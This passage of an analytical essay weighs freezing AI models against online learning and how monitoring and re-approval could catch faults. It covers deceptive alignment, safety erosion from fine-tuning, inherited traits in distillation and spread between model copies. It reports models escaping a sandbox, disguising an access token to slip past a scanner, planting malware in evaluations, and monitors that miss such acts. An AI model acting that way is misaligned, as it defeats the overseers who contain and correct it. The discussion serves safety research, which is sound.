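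The flawed software had been in use since 2012 or earlier, and the researchers told Infineon about it early in 2017. Affected chips held certificates under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. A functional test would not have revealed the flaw, because every key produced valid signatures and decrypted messages correctly. The weakness was visible only in the mathematical pattern of the keys, which outsiders noticed when they compared large numbers of public keys from different products.

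Estonia had issued about 750,000 identity cards with the affected chip, and its citizens used them for banking, prescriptions and voting. In November 2017 the government suspended the cards' digital certificates, and people could not use their cards online until they had updated them. The chips also supported another type of key, so most people could keep their card and update it over the internet or at a service point, but the country still had to organise an emergency renewal for more than half its population.

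### When a certificate discourages repair

A Common Criteria certificate covers a named version of a product. If the manufacturer changes the product, even to fix a flaw, the certifier has to decide whether the certificate can extend to the new version or a new evaluation is needed. In the meantime, a customer who is allowed to buy only certified products can buy the flawed version but not the repaired one.

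The cost of a new evaluation can discourage a manufacturer from repairing a fault that only it knows about. Suppose, with invented figures, that a repair would cost €50,000 and prevent €200,000 in expected claims. The manufacturer would save money by making it. If the repair also required a new evaluation costing €300,000, it would lose money, even though the product would be safer. The manufacturer might wait and include the repair in the next major version. The FDA's rules can create a similar incentive, because changing a feature that prevents significant harm may require a new submission.

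It is unclear how often this happens. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis that found 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates, so approval does not stop manufacturers from changing their products. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved when their study ended, 20 of them after more than three years, but they did not establish why. The first Epic model suggests that re-approval is often not the main obstacle. It had no FDA clearance to lose, but more than 100 organisations kept using it, perhaps because the replacement needed local training and testing.

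Regulators also have good reason to review changes. Volkswagen presented its 2014 update as a repair, and a regulator who accepted that description would have approved a better way to cheat on emissions tests. The FDA has sought a compromise in which manufacturers can get certain kinds of change approved in advance.

### How far the comparison with AI models goes

Two cars were enough to raise the alarm about hundreds of thousands because they all ran the same software. Similarly, if an assessor finds a dangerous tendency in one copy of a frozen language model, every other copy has it too. The assessor can show that such a fault exists without a random sample of users, but still needs one to estimate how often the fault causes trouble.

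The 6.3% of devices with a recall and the 43.4% of recalls in the first year can't serve as estimates for language models. A sepsis model produces one score for one purpose, and the hospital usually has a record within days of whether the patient met a definition of sepsis. A general-purpose language model does thousands of tasks, and often nobody learns whether its answer was right. Regulators also had the legal power to demand reports about those products, but most developers of language models are not subject to such a power.

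Repair can be much faster for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, while some Volkswagen owners waited years for an approved fix. Copies of a model with open weights are in users' hands, as Estonian identity cards are, but the developer can't suspend them the way Estonia could suspend the cards' certificates.

Outsiders in all three fields could also get the evidence they needed without the manufacturer's permission, which they often cannot do with AI. The Michigan researchers had their own hospital's records, the West Virginia team could drive a car fitted with test equipment, and the researchers who found ROCA could examine public keys. Anyone can question a public language model, but only the developer can see most of what it does in use, and outsiders need the developer's permission to test a model it uses only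 internally.

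## Whether further training removes faults or adds them

Volkswagen's 2014 software update made its cars better at cheating on emissions tests, and OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users. A developer who freezes a model avoids adding faults through updates but keeps the faults the model already has. The alternative is online learning, in which training continues while people use the model. Whether this makes the model safer depends on how many faults the training removes and how many it adds.

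### The case for freezing

The simplest argument for freezing a model is that the evaluation report still describes the model in use. With online learning, the report gradually goes out of date, and nobody can say exactly when. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, that learns from security researchers who discuss software flaws for legitimate reasons. It gets better at exploiting those flaws, though nobody intended this, and the evaluators' finding that it had little such ability is no longer true. Constant testing might not solve the problem, because a model that learns from every conversation also learns from the tests and may learn to pass them without becoming safer.

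The order of training matters too. Much of a developer's safety training comes after the model has acquired most of its abilities, so there is little further training that could overwrite it. With online learning, the latest training always comes from whatever users ask for and reward. Barez points out that a network doesn't keep safety in a separate set of weights, so an update that teaches the model a new skill can also change the weights that make it refuse dangerous requests.

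Freezing also lets evidence build up. In the earlier example of an assistant with 10 million conversations a day, 10,000 tests without a failure left an upper limit of 3,000 failures a day. If the model stays the same and reviewers find no failures in a random 10,000 conversations every day for a year, they will have checked 3.65 million, and the limit falls to about eight failures a day. If the developer changes the weights every week, reviewers can check at most 70,000 conversations from each version, and the limit falls only to about 430.

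Some of the old evidence may carry over to a new version. Let $\Delta$ be the extra failure rate from inputs that the update made worse. Then

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + \Delta$$

The old record limits $p_{\text{old}}$ but not $\Delta$. An engineer may have good reason to expect $\Delta$ to be small after a minor update, but that reason has to come from knowledge of how updates behave.

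Companies face the same problem when they use evidence from one model to judge the next. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* considers the argument that earlier models did not spread bad behaviour during deployment, so a somewhat more capable one probably won't either. It finds this argument fairly reasonable if the earlier deployments were representative of the new one, but notably weaker when the model's capabilities have increased.

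### The case against freezing

Freezing a model stops it from learning from corrections. Barez notes that a frozen CodeBot can repeat a mistake in a team's code after they have corrected it a hundred times. The developer can fix it in the next version, but users have to put up with it until then.

A more worrying possibility is that a model behaves well only to avoid modification, and that freezing it removes its reason to do so. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this deceptive alignment and illustrates it with a robot on a small grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can change the robot only after the first two.

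If the robot goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, training doesn't change its objective and it can go to B in the other three, so waiting is the better strategy for reaching B. An assessor who watched only the first two episodes would approve the robot and wrongly expect it to keep going to A.

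For this to happen in a real model, Hubinger and colleagues argue, three conditions must hold:

1. The model has an objective that extends beyond the next change to its weights.
2. It has some understanding of what the training process is selecting for.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

Freezing makes the third condition easier to meet. But the paper treats deceptive alignment as hypothetical and distinguishes whether the conditions are possible from whether they are likely. A frozen model also still faces some threat, because the developer can withdraw it, as OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. A model that expected its developer to notice bad behaviour and replace it would still have a reason to behave well, so the strength of this objection depends partly on how good the monitoring is.

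### Whether online learning answers the objection

If a model loses its reason to behave well when training ends, perhaps training should continue indefinitely. An automatic update could follow bad behaviour faster than a human decision to shut the model down, and the model might recognise the threat of an update more easily.

The main reply is that online learning amounts to a long series of ordinary training runs, each followed by a very short deployment. At step $t$, the model has trained on steps 1 to $t-1$ and acts with the resulting weights. A hidden objective is therefore no less likely after $n$ steps of online learning than after $n$ steps of ordinary training. An online learner's mistakes are more dangerous, though, because it can affect real accounts and files, whereas ordinary training usually happens in a closed environment.

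The reply also points out that training corrects a fault only after the model has acted on it. If a model wrongly rejects refund claims, an update after the tenth case helps the eleventh customer, but an update won't restore a hospital's records if the model has deleted the only copy. A sufficiently capable model might also interfere with the updates, which would remove the threat of modification even though nobody had planned to stop training.

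The two sides disagree about how much it helps to correct a fault after it has caused harm. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each day of committing some harmful act. If it stays frozen for a year, the expected number of such acts is 3.65. If online learning removes the fault after the first act, the expected number falls to 0.97, but the chance of at least one act is 97% in both cases. Perfect correction therefore prevents most of the harm if each act is minor, but none of it if the first act is catastrophic.

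This calculation assumes that the prospect of correction does not affect the model's behaviour, but it might if the model is deceptively aligned. The equivalence concerns how likely a model is to have a hidden objective. The reply seems right about that, but it leaves open whether online learning makes the model less likely to act on that objective. Even if online learning does delay such action, the delay is not clearly good. An early failure that people can recover from gives them a warning, while a model that waits longer may act when more depends on it.

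Continued training also has trouble changing an objective that doesn't show in the model's outputs, because training changes a model according to those outputs. If the model behaves exactly as its trainers want, its real objective has almost no effect on what it outputs, so training puts little pressure on that objective to change. Hubinger and colleagues describe the objective as "crystallizing" at this point, although random drift could still alter it. Planted backdoors have persisted through safety training, which is consistent with this but does not show that objectives that arise naturally in training would persist in the same way.

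So online learning is most promising for faults that are visible and reversible. Even for those, its value depends on what else each update changes.

### When one harmless update is enough

The theorem in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* does not establish how easily a language model could pass its tests and then fail after an update. For the paper's experiments, researchers deliberately made fragile versions of two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They compared these with the originals before and after a single gradient step, which is one small adjustment to the weights. The step trained the models on ordinary instructions with harmless answers.

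These are the results for Llama. The private information concerned invented authors.

| Test | Original, before | Original, after | Fragile, before | Fragile, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 97.5% | 97.3% | 95.4% | 8.5% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 58.8% | 58.2% | 54.9% | 6.2% |
| Private information revealed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Before the update, the fragile versions looked much like the originals. Mistral's fragile version also fell, from 94.8% to 4.4%, on the same set of harmful requests.

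More training of the same kind did not repair the damage. After 200 steps, the fragile Llama gave safe answers 18.5% of the time if it kept training on the original examples, and 31.7% if it trained on new ones from the same collection. The type of data mattered a good deal, though. After a single step on mathematics problems, the model still gave safe answers 92.3% of the time. A developer who tested an update on mathematics data could therefore wrongly conclude that the model was safe to update with other data.

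One harmless training step barely changed the original models' results, which suggests that ordinary models are not usually this fragile. The paper does not claim that extreme fragility arises in normal training, and it leaves open whether milder forms do. Its results matter most to someone who gets a model from an untrusted supplier and plans to adapt it. Clean test results would then be good evidence only about the model as delivered.

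### How ordinary fine-tuning can erode safety

Less extreme damage occurs in models that nobody has sabotaged. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on one subject after another, as a company might when adapting a model to new kinds of work. They used 5,000 ordinary examples for each subject. After each subject, they calculated a safety score out of 100 by averaging the model's scores for refusing harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from bias.

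| Latest subject | Ordinary fine-tuning | With 10% safety examples added | With SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| Programming | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

Training on the first three subjects lowered the model's safety score by 47.8 points. The order made little difference, since the final score after medicine, law and programming was between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six possible orders. Mistral-7B's score fell by a similar amount, from 88.7 to 39.2. Llama's score on a standard test of general knowledge fell only from 46.1 to 44.8, so a developer who checked only the model's abilities could miss the loss of safety.

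SafeAnchor is a method for limiting this loss. It first uses 500 safety examples to estimate which directions of change in the weights most affect safe behaviour. During fine-tuning, it removes most of the change in those directions and penalises shifts in the model's answers to the safety examples. After training on each subject, it tests the model and briefly retrains it if the refusal rate has dropped too far.

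With SafeAnchor, the model lost 6.2 points over the first three subjects, so the method avoided 41.6 of the 47.8 points of damage. The model learned the new subjects almost as well, with an average score of 61.4 compared with 62.7 for ordinary fine-tuning. Almost all the benefit came from preventing damage, and the final stage of testing and retraining added only 1.5 points. This is weak support for the idea that a developer can let safety decline and repair it afterwards.

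SafeAnchor's score also kept falling, by about two points with each subject. At that rate, weekly updates would reduce it to zero within a year, although nobody has tested sequences that long. The models tested were old and small, and a frontier developer would normally repeat its safety training and tests before releasing a new version. The experiment is more relevant to customers who adapt an open-weight model without repeating these steps, and to online learning that takes most of its data from ordinary work.

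### What a certified update guarantees

SafeAnchor usually preserves safety but does not guarantee it. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to prove before an update that the new model will keep a minimum level of performance on an earlier task.

Their method looks for a region of possible weights around the current ones in which every model meets the requirement. In the simplest version, the region is a box that gives each weight $\theta_i$ a lower limit $\ell_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$:

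$$\ell_i \le \theta_i \le u_i$$

For each test example, a program calculates a range that contains every output the network could produce while each weight stays within set limits. These ranges give a lower bound on the network's test accuracy for all weights within the limits. The developer can then train the model on any data by any method and the bound will still hold, provided they move any weight that passes a limit back to that limit.

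The test examples are only a sample, so the guarantee needs a margin for chance. For accuracy measured on $N$ independent examples, with a probability $\beta$ that the guarantee is wrong, the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

With 10,000 examples and $\beta = 0.05$, the margin for sampling error is about 1.2 percentage points. If the worst accuracy in the box is 91.2% on the sample, the developer can certify about 90%.

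This doesn't contradict the theorem in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, because that theorem applies to tests of inputs and outputs, while the guarantee's proof uses the weights. But the guarantee covers only the requirement the developer wrote down. If the original evaluation missed a fault, an update inside the box may remove it, preserve it or make it worse. The guarantee also concerns average accuracy, so a model could stay above the minimum while making new mistakes on examples it used to get right.

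The method is far from covering a whole language model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues applied it to a small network that reads handwritten digits and to the final layer of an image classifier. They also used frozen language models to turn text into lists of numbers, and certified updates to a single layer that classified those lists, for example as hate speech or not. In deeper and wider networks, the calculated ranges become too loose, and keeping a useful guarantee can leave the early layers with almost no room to change.

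Barez proposes a looser version of the same idea. A model that learns in use would have to stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state, and a larger change would trigger a new evaluation. The distance is hard to choose, because in the fragile models one small step removed nearly all the safe answers. Until proofs can cover whole language models, a developer who changes the weights has to test the new checkpoint.

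### How a fault can pass to later models

Replacing a frozen model may not remove its faults. Developers often train a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. This process, called distillation, can pass on traits that do not appear in the training text.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who instructed a teacher model to prefer something, such as owls, and had it write unrelated material, such as lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning. Misalignment can pass between models in the same way, even after researchers have filtered the data for any reference to it.

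They also proved that one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, if both started from the same weights. A simplified calculation shows why. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small amount $d$, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. At the start, the student's outputs differ from the teacher's by about $Jd$. With squared error as the measure of difference, a training step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by about $\eta J^\top J d$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

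$$d^\top\left(\eta J^\top J d\right) = \eta\,\lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's movement towards the teacher can't be negative, whatever the subject of the training data. But this movement does not guarantee that the student will acquire a particular trait.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the effect does not appear when the teacher and student come from different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the effect mainly as the student learning a steering vector, a consistent shift in its activations that reproduces the teacher's bias. Egan and colleagues cite two studies in which the trait disappeared when the student was tested with a different system prompt from the one used in training.

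A fault that nobody identifies during certification may pass to a model's successor. Suppose a company approves a model with an undetected political bias and uses it to write programming exercises for training a successor built on the same base model. Filtering the exercises for political content would find nothing to remove, and the successor might still inherit the bias. The two models' faults would then be related, so the company could not assume that replacing the first model had removed its faults. Nobody yet knows whether such traits survive several rounds of distillation, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* recommends studying the question.

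Egan and colleagues also propose a way to find an inherited trait without knowing what it is. The teacher writes several datasets for different tasks, and a separate copy of the base model trains on each. The trait should change the weights in nearly the same way every time, while the skills for each task should change them by differing amounts. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ measures how the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

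$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

The inverse of $S$ gives less weight to directions that vary a lot, so the remainder should mostly be the trait. When the researchers exaggerated the change in this direction, the model began mentioning the preferred animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the change suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill.

These were harmless preferences in a model with 7 billion parameters. The calculation also produces a direction even when there is no trait to find, so someone has to exaggerate that direction and interpret the result. The calculation still lets a developer look for inherited faults that filtering the training data cannot remove.

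### How bad behaviour can spread with fixed weights

A model's behaviour can change after its weights are frozen, because it also depends on what the model reads. Copies of one model may work in the same codebase, read the same memory files or find each other's posts on the internet. If one copy writes something that leads others to misbehave, the misbehaviour can spread even though every copy has the weights that the assessors tested.

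Redwood Research considers this the most plausible way for models in the near future to become consistently hostile to their developers' aims. A model might start out with largely good aims and adopt a dangerous one only when someone gives it an unusually ambitious real-world task, whereas deceptive alignment requires a model to hide its objective through most of its training and testing. If the dangerous aim extended far into the future, the copy that adopted it would also have a reason to pass it on to other copies, which could then help achieve it.

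Redwood's example of spread in practice is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. This suggests that an odd persona can spread during use, but it is weak evidence that a hidden long-term aim would spread too, because anyone could see the posts. Redwood judged that more dangerous kind of spread quite unlikely with the models of the time, which were not reliable or stealthy enough. It expected this obstacle to weaken as models improved.

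How far the behaviour spreads depends on $R$, the average number of other sessions that each affected session passes it on to. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 sessions go wrong independently. If $R$ is 0.5, they lead to 50 more, then 25, and so on, and the total never exceeds about 200. If $R$ is 1.2, the twentieth round of spread alone adds more than 3,800 affected sessions.

Testing single sessions before release can help estimate how often the behaviour starts. It gives little information about $R$, which depends on how much the copies share and how quickly someone removes the text that affects them. Two companies could therefore get very different results from the same frozen checkpoint if one gives each session a fresh memory and the other lets thousands of sessions write to the same files.

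## How much monitoring and re-testing would find

A developer can keep looking for faults in a model without changing its weights. Post-approval monitoring means reviewing evidence from real use, and re-certification means making a new approval decision, usually after more tests. If the model runs on the developer's servers, monitoring is likely to find an ordinary fault much faster than re-certification, mainly because it covers far more conversations. Re-certification is most useful when the assessors test something they haven't tested before.

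### A rare fault in a busy product

Suppose the assistant that passed 10,000 test conversations fails in one conversation in 100,000. The evaluation had about a 90% chance of missing this fault. The assistant now handles 10 million real conversations a day, so it fails about 100 times a day.

Suppose reviewers read a random share $r$ of the $N$ daily conversations and recognise a share $s$ of the failures they read. If the failure rate is $p$, then on average

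$$\text{failures before discovery} = \frac{1}{rs}, \qquad \text{days before discovery} = \frac{1}{Nprs}$$

Reviewers who read 1% of conversations and recognise half the failures they read will find the first one after about 200 failures on average, which takes two days. They have a 3% chance of finding none in a week. The first formula doesn't contain $p$, so a rarer fault takes longer to find but does no more harm in the meantime.

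Suppose assessors instead repeat the evaluation every year with 10,000 fresh conversations and recognise every failure. Each repeat has about a 9.5% chance of finding the fault, and 36,500 failures occur between repeats.

| Method | Average time to find the fault | Failures by then |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that reads 1% and recognises half | 2 days | 200 |
| Monitor that reads 1% and recognises one in 100 | 100 days | 10,000 |
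| 10,000 fresh tests every month | 10.5 months | 32,000 |
| 300,000 fresh tests every year | Just over a year | 38,000 |
| 10,000 fresh tests every year | 10.5 years | 384,000 |

Much of the monitor's advantage comes from checking 100,000 conversations a day, ten times as many as the whole evaluation covered. If assessors had run 300,000 tests before release, they would have had a 95% chance of finding the fault, provided the tests had the same mix of conversations as real use. That mix is hard to reproduce in advance, but a monitor gets it automatically if it samples real traffic.

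The two-day figure also leaves out false alarms. If the reviewers wrongly flag one harmless conversation in 1,000, they will raise 100 false alarms a day and one correct alarm every two days, so someone has to work through about 200 false alarms for each real failure found. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists the burden of false alarms as one measure of a good monitor, along with missed severe actions and the time it takes to detect and contain a problem.

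Someone also has to be looking for the right thing. Anthropic's logs contained Haiku 4.5's false police tip for 72 days before anyone found it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a composite case from several companies in which a model's answers became longer, slowing the service and filling storage. Nobody had set an alert for length, and the team noticed three weeks later while going through old support tickets.

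### Why repeating a test finds so little

The yearly test in the table at least uses fresh conversations. If assessors rerun the same prompts on the same weights with randomness turned off, they should get the same answers. Such a rerun can check the servers, but it can't reveal anything new about the weights.

With randomness switched on, how useful it is to repeat the test depends on the fault. If every conversation has the same one-in-100,000 chance of failure, the repeat has a 9.5% chance of finding the fault, whether the prompts are old or new. If the model fails only on one unusual kind of request, and always fails on it, rerunning prompts that don't include that request will never find the fault.

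Regular inspection makes more sense for machines because their parts wear out. Golay (2005), in *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, considers standby equipment, such as an emergency generator, that can break without anyone noticing until the next test. If it breaks at a constant rate $\lambda$ and the tests are a time $T$ apart, the chance that it is already broken at time $t$ after a test is about $\lambda t$. Averaged over the interval, the share of time for which it is unavailable is

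$$\bar Q \approx Q_0 + \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

where $Q_0$ covers defects that the test does not check for. With one breakdown per 10,000 hours and a test every 1,000 hours, the second term is 5%. Testing twice as often would halve it but would not change $Q_0$.

A frozen model's weights don't wear out, so $\lambda$ is zero for faults in the weights. A fault that the tests cannot detect belongs in $Q_0$, and the interval between tests makes no difference to it. Golay also calculates the best interval, given that testing and repair take the equipment out of service for an average of $c$ hours each time:

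$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda}}$$

In his example, $c$ is 25.6 hours and the best interval is about 716 hours. If the equipment broke down 100 times less often, the best interval would be ten times as long. With no wear, the formula gives an infinite interval, meaning the same test is never worth repeating.

### When another test is worthwhile

A changed test can reveal a fault that many repeats of the old one would miss. Suppose assessors learn roughly what sets off the assistant's fault and write tests in which that situation is ten times as common as in real use. Their 10,000 tests would have a 63% chance of revealing the fault. If the situation were 100 times as common, the tests would almost certainly reveal it.

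Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The audits had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was a simulation. Anthropic then built such an exercise and ran it on eight existing models. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5, the lowest of the eight.

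These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models that caused severe harm had treated at least part of the situation as fake. But the exercise shows how much a new scenario can reveal about a model that has already passed its tests. At a rate of 31%, ten runs of the new scenario would have a 98% chance of producing at least one severely harmful action, without another 10,000 of the old tests.

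The conditions of use can also change while the weights stay fixed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists shifts in prompts, users, retrieved documents and available tools, as well as new attacks. Golay's formula applies here too, with $\lambda$ as the rate of such changes. If assessors review a model once a year and a useful new test can appear at any time, they will wait six months on average before using it. In the example, that delay would lead to about 18,000 failures.

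A certifier could avoid most of the delay by testing again whenever something relevant happens, such as a new method of evaluation, a serious incident with a related model, a new use, or wider permissions. I think these triggers matter more than scheduled dates for a frozen model. Scheduled tests are still useful as a backup, because someone has to notice a trigger and report it, and a developer may prefer not to.

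### Checking every day without constant false alarms

A developer may tolerate a low rate of minor failures and want an alarm only if the true rate is higher. If the developer runs a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate on each day's data, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches 95% within two months.

Sequential testing solves this problem by keeping a running score and limiting the chance that it will ever cross the alarm line by mistake. Let $p_0$ be the tolerated rate of recognised failures and $p_1$ a higher rate that the developer wants to detect. The score starts at 1, and each reviewed conversation multiplies it by

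$$\frac{p_1}{p_0} \text{ after a recognised failure,} \qquad \frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} \text{ otherwise}$$

If the true rate is $p_0$, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with €1 and can't borrow has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching €20, however long the game lasts. So if the alarm sounds when the score reaches 20, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the reviewers check after every conversation.

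Suppose the developer tolerates one recognised failure per million reviewed conversations. Reviewers who recognise half of the assistant's failures will see five per million, so $p_1$ is five per million. Each recognised failure multiplies the score by five, and a day's review of 100,000 conversations with no recognised failures multiplies it by about 0.67. Three recognised failures in the first four and a half days would set off the alarm, as would four in the first eight and a half. On average, the alarm takes about nine days to go off, by which time the assistant has failed about 900 times. That is slower than the two days in the table because a single failure is no longer enough evidence. If a fault is so serious that one confirmed case would justify action, the developer shouldn't wait for the score.

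The method needs a value for $p_1$, and a poor choice can make it slow or cause it to miss smaller increases. Singh used a monitor that averages the scores for many possible values, and tested it on AI agents doing simulated banking tasks. An attacker that knew the monitor's rule and could see its current score caused an average of 12 security violations per 24 tasks without the monitor and 3.81 with it. The monitor raised no alarm in 48 runs without an attack. But an alarm ended the run, so the agents completed only about half as many tasks, which accounts for some of the drop in violations.

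A monitor may also need adjusting when the model changes. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), false alarms stayed within the limit when a smaller language model replaced the original. The system's miss rate was 9.9%, within its 10% target, when it was calibrated on fresh data from the new model, but rose to 16.4% when it was calibrated on the old model's scores. Freezing a model avoids this problem until the model is replaced.

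### What monitoring has found so far

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how monitored use of an internal model, which can work on a problem for very long periods, revealed behavior that the company's tests had missed. In one task, the model had instructions to post its results only on the company's Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub because the task's documentation said to. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together later.

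The second case shows why reviewers should read whole sessions. If they sampled 1% of individual actions, they would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing both steps of a two-step trick. If they sampled 1% of sessions, the chance would be 1 in 100.

OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It did not give a detection rate. Because the replay used situations the company already knew about, it is weaker evidence about new ones.

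IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to investigate. It found no real cases at the highest level of severity. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported independently, and more. Like any check against known cases, this comparison doesn't estimate how much both the monitor and the employees missed.

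*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs and clear dishonesty in fewer than 0.0002%. These rates are low, but in a product that produced 10 million outputs a day, monitoring could still find up to 1,000 such attempts and 20 cases of clear dishonesty daily.

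Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the share of failures that monitors miss in customers' ordinary use of a frontier model, or measured results from a scheduled re-certification of one. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring after deployment as largely absent and points out that the United States has no standard, compulsory channel for reporting AI failures. The two-day and ten-year figures are therefore calculated from assumed rates, and nobody can yet check them against a record of failures actually found.

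### Attackers and irreversible harm

The calculation assumes that failures keep occurring until someone finds one. An attacker who knows a backdoor's trigger can stop before then. With the monitor in the example, each use of the trigger has a one-in-200 chance of being discovered, so an attacker who uses it 20 times has a 90% chance of going unnoticed. Fresh test conversations would almost never contain the trigger. Reading every conversation would raise the chance of discovery to one half per use, and a probe that detects an active backdoor might do better, but the attacker may need only one success.

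A monitor can prevent a catastrophic first failure only by acting before the harm occurs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) measures delay within a task as the share of steps the model has completed when a correct alarm sounds. An alarm halfway through a ten-step task would come too late if the model deleted the only copy of a database at step three. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for test environments that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier can prevent a first failure only if it recognises the attempt.

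A limited release also reduces the harm done before a fault is found. Suppose the developer first gives the assistant 1% of its eventual traffic, or 100,000 conversations a day, and the reviewers read them all. They read as many conversations as before and still need two days on average to find the fault, but the assistant fails only about twice in that time instead of 200 times. A limited release seems very worthwhile for ordinary faults, but it can't rule out a catastrophe on the first day, and it may attract different users from the full release.

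### Blind spots and open weights

Reading a conversation does not always reveal the harm it causes. A patient may follow plausible but wrong medical advice and become ill months later. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) notes that the correct answers needed to judge a deployed system may arrive late or never. If reviewers recognise none of the failures, $s$ is zero and reading more conversations will not find them. The developer would need evidence of what happened afterwards, such as medical records.

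*CENTRY* (2026) describes a method by Zhang and colleagues that combines many machine judgements with a small number of correct ones to track risk continuously. The method could show that a machine judge is missing a common kind of harm. It would help less with the assistant's fault, because 1,000 carefully checked conversations would have a 99% chance of containing no failures.

A monitor can also miss the same faults as the evaluator. Suppose the same AI judge grades the tests and monitors the traffic, and it always recognises half the kinds of fault and never recognises the rest. On average it still recognises half, but the two-day figure no longer applies, because the judge will either find the assistant's fault in about a day or never find it.

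When a model passes the evaluation, any fault it still has is more likely to be one the judge can't recognise, especially if the fault is common. A fault that occurs once in 2,000 conversations has only a 0.7% chance of going undetected in 10,000 tests if the judge can recognise it, but is certain to go undetected if the judge can't. If the two cases were equally likely before the evaluation, the odds after it are about 150 to one that the same judge will never find the fault in use.

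Real monitors have shown related weaknesses. When Anthropic tested monitors on records of its cybersecurity incidents, the ones that read the model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. Newer monitors that block escapes from the test environment reliably caught the behaviour.

A monitor that reads a model's internal activations can also make the same mistakes as the model. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a request for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Gemma-3-12B refused this harmless request, and a monitor reading its activations also flagged it as harmful. This error was a false alarm, but a monitor that copies a model's judgement could also miss dangers that the model fails to recognise.

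A developer therefore has good reason to use different kinds of monitoring and to involve people. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends combining automated alerts with human review, user reports and information from trusted researchers. User reports helped expose GPT-4o's flattery.

Open weights remove most of the developer's ability to monitor or correct a model. Suppose 90% of the assistant's conversations take place on copies that other people run. The developer can sample only the remaining million conversations a day, which contain ten failures. If it reads 1% of these conversations, it will need 20 days on average to find the fault. By then, the assistant will have failed about 2,000 times across all copies. The developer can then repair its own service, but the other copies will together keep failing about 90 times a day until their owners replace them.

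Vadlamani and colleagues point out that users can evaluate an open-weight model for themselves. Outsiders can also run backdoor scanners that need the weights, and may find a fault the developer missed. But nobody can recall the copies of the model, so the evaluation before release matters more than any later one.

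## Rules for monitoring, changing and re-approving a model

As of December 2026, most rules on AI products call for a new review when the product changes. A frozen model does not change, so it is reviewed again for flaws its approvers missed only if the rules also set a date for a new review or call for one when there is evidence of harm.

### Planned changes to medical devices

A manufacturer that retrains a medical algorithm would often need a new FDA review before selling the result. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a set of future changes together with the device. The manufacturer describes them in a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

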